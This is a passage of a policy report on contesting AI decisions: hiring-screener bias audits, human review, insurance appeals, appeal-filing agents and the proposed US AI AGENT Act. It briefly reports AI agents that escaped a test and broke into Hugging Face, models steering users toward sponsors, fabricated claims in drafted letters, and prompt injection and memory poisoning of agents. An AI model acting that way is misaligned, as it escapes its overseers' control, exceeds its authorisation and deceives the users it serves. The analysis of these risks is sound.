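| 20 | 4 and 6 | 0.67 | 0.22 to 2.0 | More than half the time |

With only 20 people in each group, the data are consistent with a screener that strongly favours men, but also with one that strongly favours women. If one more woman had passed, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would have been 0.83, and the employer would have looked fine. With 200 people in each group and the same pass rates, one more woman passing would move the ratio only to 0.68. An audit that publishes the ratio without the number of people in each group and how many passed is therefore close to useless.

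The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so a low ratio needs investigation before anyone draws a conclusion. The city requires figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, two of the grounds on which Mobley is suing.

The larger problem is that few employers published audits. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Because each employer decides for itself whether its software needs auditing, an outsider cannot tell whether one that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

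In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one apparent breach among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Complaints also went to the wrong place. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines.

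### Whether human reviewers correct the software

These rights to review depend on a person catching the software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with a neutral one, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured the same race in up to 90% of cases.

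This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on a recruiter to correct a biased ranking. But the researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications, so the CVs gave participants no reason to reject the recommendation, and they may have used it to break a tie. The experiment does not show that they would have followed the system against clear evidence.

People did better in a real office where they had such evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who decide which reports to investigate. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records as well as a risk score from the software. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nothing on the screen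 marked it as wrong.

A reviewer should therefore read the CV and reach a view before seeing the score. The file should also include the applicant's objection, because it shows the reviewer which line matters. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence supports this approach, but a company could comply on paper while giving its reviewer 200 files a day, too many to read properly. It would be useful to publish how many decisions each reviewer overturns, since none in a thousand reviews would suggest either that the software is extremely accurate or that the reviewer isn't really checking its decisions.

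### How few people appeal

Health insurance has the best figures on appeals, because American insurers have to report them. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, covers insurance that people buy for themselves on the federal exchange. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims and won 44% of those appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for older and disabled people. Fewer than one in eight refusals of advance approval led to an appeal, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

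People seldom appeal even when they have written reasons, a deadline and a reviewer who often agrees with them. Some of those who did not appeal had no case. Others were ill, did not know they could appeal, or found it less trouble to pay. The gap between the two kinds of plan may also reflect what was at stake. A refusal before treatment can stop the treatment, and a doctor will often help to fight it, whereas the marketplace figures concern claims, many of them for care the patient had already received.

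Appeals cover only the refusals that people challenge, so neither a high success rate nor a small number of complaints shows how many of an insurer's refusals are wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 people appeal and 80 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has reviewed the other 900.

| Wrong refusals among the 900 without an appeal | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate |
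|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 8% |
| 90 | 170 | 17% |
| 450 | 530 | 53% |
| 900 | 980 | 98% |

Every row is consistent with the same 80 reversals. The correct row is probably nearer the top of the table, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the appeals alone are not enough to show which row is correct.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the 900. An independent reviewer could take 100 of them, mixed with approved requests so the reviewer can't tell how each was originally decided, and decide each one afresh. If 10 of the 100 denials were wrong, the best estimate is 90 wrong denials among the 900, which puts the overall error rate at 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate lies between about 13% and 24%, a far narrower range than 8% to 98%. The ten people found to have been wrongly denied should also get their treatment.

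Employers could do the same with rejected CVs, although a wrong rejection is harder to define in hiring than in insurance, where the policy either covers a treatment or does not. A recruiter who reads 100 rejected applications without seeing their scores can at least say how many of the applicants she would have invited to interview.

### From one reversal to a change in the system

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. That happens only if somebody records why each decision was reversed, not just that it was. If the record says that the software misread the date format, for example, the operator can search for every CV with that format and screen those people again, including the ones who never complained. If several employers share the screener, the operator should tell all of them about the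 error.

The applicant has little reason to force any of this once she has her interview. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for treating affected people as rights holders, including several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a trade union or tenants' association could raise the pattern with the operator without waiting for one member to prove her own case. It is hard to decide who speaks for a group such as "applicants with unusual date formats", whose members do not know they belong to it.

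### Agents that file challenges

An agent could do much of the work for people who give up because appealing is tedious. Suppose an insurer refuses a patient's $300 claim, and 44% of similar appeals succeed. The appeal is worth 0.44 × $300, or $132, on average. If it takes five hours and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs her $150, so she is right not to bother. If an agent cuts her work to one hour, the cost falls to $30 and the appeal becomes worthwhile.

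An agent could find faults that one person cannot see. If 40 employers rejected a job applicant, her agent could ask each of them for the data they hold on her and compare the answers. If 12 of them wrongly list her last job as ending in 2019, she has found the error and good evidence that a shared system caused it. But the agent can do this only where the law requires employers to answer, and it cannot appeal a decision that nobody told her about.

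Whether this helps her depends on the agent getting the facts right. A language model that drafts a persuasive letter may add a symptom she never had, and the insurer will treat it as her statement, as the benefits agency did with the second adult. She should see each factual claim next to its supporting document and approve it before the agent sends it. She also has to trust the operator with her medical records.

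Companies that sell such services have not always tested them. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never checking whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. A high success rate is weak evidence that an agent helps. An agent that won 75% of its appeals for Medicare Advantage patients, for example, would be doing worse than the existing average. A fair test would assign similar refusals at random to the agent or to ordinary help, and count missed deadlines and false statements as well as wins.

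When AI agents make appeals easier to file, they also add to the work of the people who decide them. If patients appeal 10 of every 1,000 refusals and each appeal takes half an hour, reviewers spend five hours on them. If agents raise the number to 300, reviewers need 150 hours. An insurer that doesn't hire more reviewers will either fall behind or use software to decide the appeals, which would deny patients the human review they were promised. Limiting appeals would hurt patients who were wrongly refused. Charging the insurer for each appeal it loses would be better because it would give the insurer a financial reason to make fewer wrong refusals.

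## Duties of loyalty and the right to change intermediary

A refund or a successful appeal corrects one result, but the operator can still take a commission on the next purchase by a user who would find it hard to leave. To address this, the law could require the operator to act in the user's interest and require large platforms to admit whichever agent the user chooses. It could also let users take their history and permissions to a new agent, and give them a say in the technical standards that agents follow.

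The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would give people a right to use an independent agent on large platforms and would require that agent to serve them. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July.

### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

American law has long required people who act for others, such as estate agents and brokers, to be loyal to their clients. A person hired to buy a shirt may not take a secret payment from the shop, work for the shop at the same time, or profit from what she learns about her client. If she takes a secret $3 commission, she generally must hand it over to the client, even if she bought the best shirt available. The client can release her from these limits, but only after she tells him the relevant facts.

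Software cannot owe a legal duty, so a duty of loyalty would have to fall on the operator, whose terms of service may deny that it acts for the user in a way that creates one. A statute could remove that doubt. Open Markets Institute and Gamba and colleagues have both called for such a duty.

Under the June draft, an agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must take the care an ordinarily prudent person would. It may use her data only as needed for the tasks she delegated, and never for advertising, profiling or sale. It may pass her authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission, and the second agent then owes her the same duties.

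| What the agent does when asked for a shirt | Ordinary agency law | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a worse shirt because the seller pays commission | Forbidden unless the user agreed after full disclosure | Forbidden, whatever she agreed to |
| Uses commission to choose between two equally good shirts | Forbidden unless she agreed after full disclosure | Possibly allowed, since she is no worse off |
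| Sells her purchase history to an advertiser | Forbidden unless she agreed after full disclosure | Forbidden, whatever she agreed to |
| Misses a cheaper shirt because it barely searched | Breach of the duty of care | Breach of the duty of care |
| Orders a shirt after she said not to | Breach of her instructions | Breach of her instructions |

The draft is stricter about consent than ordinary law, because no contract or ticked box can waive its duties. It seems more lenient about commissions that do no harm. Sen. Mark Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that agents could earn money from advertising that does not rely on tracking users, and potentially from affiliate links, as long as they do not put their own interests above the consumer's.

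The draft prohibits conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software, but a commission goes to the company behind the software. A regulator would probably read the phrase to include the company, and the ban on defying a user's reasonable expectations would cover many of the same cases. Clearer wording would still give operators less room to argue that the prohibition doesn't cover commissions.

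A duty of loyalty to the user does not protect anyone else. The brother in the benefits case is not the agent's user, so the duty to avoid foreseeable harm would not cover the loss of his benefits. A perfectly loyal agent might also reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of them an hour before dinner. In hiring, the employer is the screener's user, so a duty of loyalty would protect the employer but not a rejected applicant.

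### How the AI AGENT Act would work

Under the bill, a custodial user agent is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform for her. Her authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The June draft defines a large platform as one that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. The definition covers social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services, among others. A small shop would not have to admit her agent, and neither would a benefits agency, because it is not an online provider of this kind.

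The arrangement would work roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.
2. The user designates the agent and sets what it may do.
3. The platform confirms that her request is genuine and admits the agent through a special interface, on the same terms as a user.
4. The agent records its actions in real time and shows her the record when she asks for it.
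5. If she withdraws her permission, the platform gets prompt notice and may shut the agent out.

Registration is meant to keep out malicious software that poses as a helpful service. Warner's office gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But the FTC may let operators register by vouching for themselves, and it has up to 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft does not say that an agent must wait for the evaluation before starting work. People who run an agent only for themselves must register just as companies do.

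The FTC could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. A certified agent would be presumed to comply with its duties unless someone showed otherwise. No such body may belong to a single agent operator or large platform, or get most of its revenue from one. But five operators could still each supply a fifth of a body's revenue, which would make it as dependent on the companies it certifies as an auditor that operators choose and pay.

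The record-keeping duty would help with some disputes. In the sofa case, the user could ask for the entry showing that the agent paid $1,200. But the draft requires a record of actions and does not mention the options the agent passed over or the reasons for its choice. It also does not say how long the operator must keep the record, so the FTC would have to set a period in its rules.

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 180 days to identify open technical standards for agents, or to write model standards where none exist. These would cover permissions that are limited and can be revoked immediately, proof of an agent's identity and registration, and records that others can audit. Mandates already cover part of this for payments, and the bill would extend the approach to messages, social media and account settings.

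The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes an introduced bill with the same main parts as the June draft: delegation, access, duties that users cannot waive, and registration. The two versions have the same official purpose, and both are 25 pages long. The firm suggests that NIST might draw on work by bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft does not name that body, but the suggestion may be the firm's own rather than a change to the bill.

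The official record for the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as its only sponsor and shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Davis Wright Tremaine's account, written after METR's August findings on OpenAI's rogue agents, described the bill as still pending there. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

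### When disloyalty shows only in the totals

Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested would favour a sponsor if the operator suggested it, so a duty of loyalty has something to prevent. Enforcing it is harder. Suppose again that a commission raises a partner shop's share of an agent's purchases from 50% to 55%. A user who bought a shirt from that shop and sued the operator would normally have to show that the commission more likely than not caused her purchase. If the commission never drives purchases away from the partner, the chance that it caused any one of them is:

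chance = (rate with commission − rate without) / rate with commission

(55 − 50) / 55 = 9%

She and every other customer of that shop would lose, even if an audit had proved beyond serious doubt that the agent was steering. The figure would exceed 50% only if the commission more than doubled the partner's share of purchases.

| Partner's share without commission | Share with commission | Chance that the commission caused a given purchase |
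|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 50% | 70% | 29% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 40% | 75% |

A regulator is better placed because it can act on the whole pattern. The June draft leaves enforcement to the FTC and gives users a way to complain but no right to sue. A "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent counts against its operator, which could lose its registration. In setting a fine, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation. But the FTC could not identify which purchases the commission had caused, and the operator would surely contest the number of affected users. If the agent were certified, the FTC would also have to overcome the presumption that it complied.

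The older rule on secret commissions avoids this difficulty. If the agent made a million such choices and the operator earned $2 on each of the partner's 550,000 sales, a court could order the operator to hand over the whole $1.1 million without asking which buyers it had steered. The operator would gain nothing from steering. An outsider can also check for a payment in the operator's accounts, which is much easier than running thousands of test purchases.

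The drawback is that commissions pay for services that many people get free. Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like those in the bill to push operators towards subscriptions, flat fees and other sources of income that create fewer conflicts of interest. Some users could not afford a subscription. A rule that allowed commissions but required the operator to credit them to the user would keep some of the benefit, but the operator would need another source of income.

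None of this addresses an agent that simply searches too little. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first page of an 88-page catalogue in every run with sales techniques, although nobody had paid it to do so. A prudent person would not read 88 pages to buy a shirt, but might to buy a laptop. The duty of care will mean little until a regulator or court says how much searching it requires. A test like those auditors use, in which the best product is already known, could supply a minimum standard.

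### Why platforms keep agents out

A user's permission may not be enough to let her agent use an online shop. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser contains an agent that can shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent accessed its site without Amazon's permission and hid that it was software. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user has the same right to access the site as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that a customer's permission does not replace the site's own. An appeals court temporarily suspended the judge's order later that month.

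The AI AGENT Act might not settle such a case. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on a site as if they were the user, as Comet does. The bill provides separate access for agents that identify themselves. Perplexity could use that access if it registered, but the bill, as the firm describes it, leaves open whether Amazon could still block an agent that came in through the browser.

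Security is a platform's best reason for keeping agents out. An agent that can act in thousands of accounts is an attractive target for prompt injection. Davis Wright Tremaine asks to what extent compulsory access would give attackers more ways in, and cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Those agents had escaped from a test and were not acting for shoppers, so the incident shows what capable agents can do when controls fail but is weaker evidence of the risk from registered agents.

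The June draft would let platforms set security and privacy standards for agents, and the FTC would publish them. A platform that refused an agent access would have to give its reasons to the agent's operator and the FTC. The operator would have 14 days (a provisional figure in the draft) to fix the problem, and could appeal. The FTC could restore access only if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the platform's evidence. The draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, so a small operator could lose most of its customers before winning.

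Platforms also argue that they invested in the catalogues, reviews and delivery systems that agents would use, and that advertising helps pay for them. According to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, platforms fear losing advertising revenue. The article also reports that Amazon keeps out rival agents, though its chief executive is open to third-party ones.

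The draft would let a platform charge agents that exceed reasonable limits on use, for example by checking a price thousands of times an hour. The fee must be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, which do not include lost advertising revenue. A platform might recover that revenue by charging sellers more, and people who shop without an agent would then bear part of the cost. But nobody has a duty to look at advertisements, and the platform loses the same revenue when a shopper without an agent ignores them.

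Of the objections to the bill, liability is the one it addresses least well. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected, the agent may have breached its duty, but the hotel still has a booking that somebody has to pay for. The bill would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and government from agents' mistakes, misuse and fraud. Platforms might therefore have to admit agents before anyone had decided who pays for the errors. A rule making the operator pay when its agent broke a recorded instruction would meet much of this objection and also benefit the user.

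The main argument for letting users choose their own agent is that an agent supplied by the platform has a conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* warns of platforms' "double agents", which appear to work for the shopper while serving the platform. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, likewise explains why platforms might restrict rival agents or steer users. Under the draft legislation, a platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents an equivalent interface and could not change the interface to undermine them.

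### What it costs to change agents

The right to choose an agent is less useful when the current one has stored a lot of information about the user. After five years, an agent may have recorded her sizes, her allergies, which shops refused her returns, and that "the usual" means oat milk. It may also hold permissions at dozens of shops. A new agent would need all of this information and these permissions again.

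Suppose an agent's disloyalty costs a user $1 on each of 40 purchases a year, and teaching a replacement would take her ten hours, which she values at $30 each:

10 × $30 = $300

$300 / $40 a year = 7.5 years

Even if she knew exactly what the agent was costing her, she would need seven and a half years to recover the cost of leaving. If she could export her history and needed only one hour to check it, she would recover the $30 cost of leaving in nine months. The longer a customer stays, therefore, the more disloyal an operator can be without losing her, unless she can take her history with her.

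The AI AGENT Act only partly protects the right to change agents. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) says that users should be able to change agents freely without losing access to platforms, and the June draft lets them use several agents at once and withdraw permission from any of them. But the draft does not require the old operator to transfer what its agent has learned. A user could ask for the record of actions, which might show 200 grocery orders, but her new agent would have to infer her nut allergy from them.

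Warner's earlier proposal, the ACCESS Act, was more explicit about moving data. According to Augusta Free Press' *Senators introduce bill to encourage competition in social media*, it would require communications platforms with over 100 million monthly users in the United States to let people export their data in a common, machine-readable format. In the EU, the GDPR gives people a right to receive the personal data they provided to a company and to have it sent to another where technically feasible. Regulators do not read this right as covering conclusions the company has drawn from the data, though much of an agent's value lies in those conclusions.

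Tech Policy Press cites telephone number portability, which lets people keep their number when they change companies, as a precedent. An agent's memory is harder to transfer than a phone number, which has one holder and means the same thing on every network. The memory is full of other people's information, such as the brother's email, and two agents may interpret the same note differently. An export would also carry any errors to the new agent, such as a false note planted by a seller's web page that the user "prefers premium brands", so the user should see what she is transferring and be able to delete entries.

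Transferring permissions requires more caution than transferring memories, because two agents with copies of the same spending limit could each spend up to it. A safer method is to export a list of permissions, have the user approve the ones she still wants, and cancel each old permission as the new one begins. The standards NIST would identify could make this practical, because they cover limited permissions and immediate withdrawal.

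### Whether open platforms would spread power

If every large platform had to admit outside agents, shops would have less control over what their customers see, and agents would have more. A shopper who now compares three sites might read only one agent's recommendation. If two or three companies ran the agents that most shoppers used, sellers would compete for those companies' favour, much as they now pay for a good position on a shopping site.

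Some of the bill's requirements favour large operators. Suppose registration, security and certification cost $500,000 a year whatever an operator's size. An operator with 10 million users would pay 5 cents per user, and one with 10,000 would pay $50. The draft's option for operators to certify themselves would lower the cost but weaken the checks. A simpler procedure for small operators, and for people who run their own agents, would help without weakening the rules for everyone.

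Other parts of the June draft work against concentration. It counts AI services as online providers, so a chatbot with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers could itself be a large platform and have to admit competitors' agents. Antitrust law would continue to apply. But a user may have fewer real alternatives than there are products. If five agents share one language model that favours products with an "Overall Pick" badge, switching between them will not avoid that bias.

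A wide choice of agents also depends on who controls the standards they use. The June draft defines an open protocol as one that anyone can obtain, free of licence fees and patent restrictions. The Model Context Protocol might meet that part of the definition, but Gamba and colleagues found that users have no formal standing in its governance. The FTC would have to consult "relevant industry stakeholders" on the rules for verifying agents' requests for data, but the draft reserves no place for users or third parties.

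The draft's complaints procedure also leaves out third parties. Only users, large platforms and, oddly, the agents themselves can complain. The woman with the benefits file could complain if the agency were covered, but her brother could not, because he is not a user of the agent that listed him. Congress could let anyone affected by an agent's action file a complaint. It could also require that consumer groups have votes, and funding to use them, in any standards body whose work NIST adopts. Those groups would still need their own engineers to tell them what a proposed standard would allow, so that they could vote usefully.
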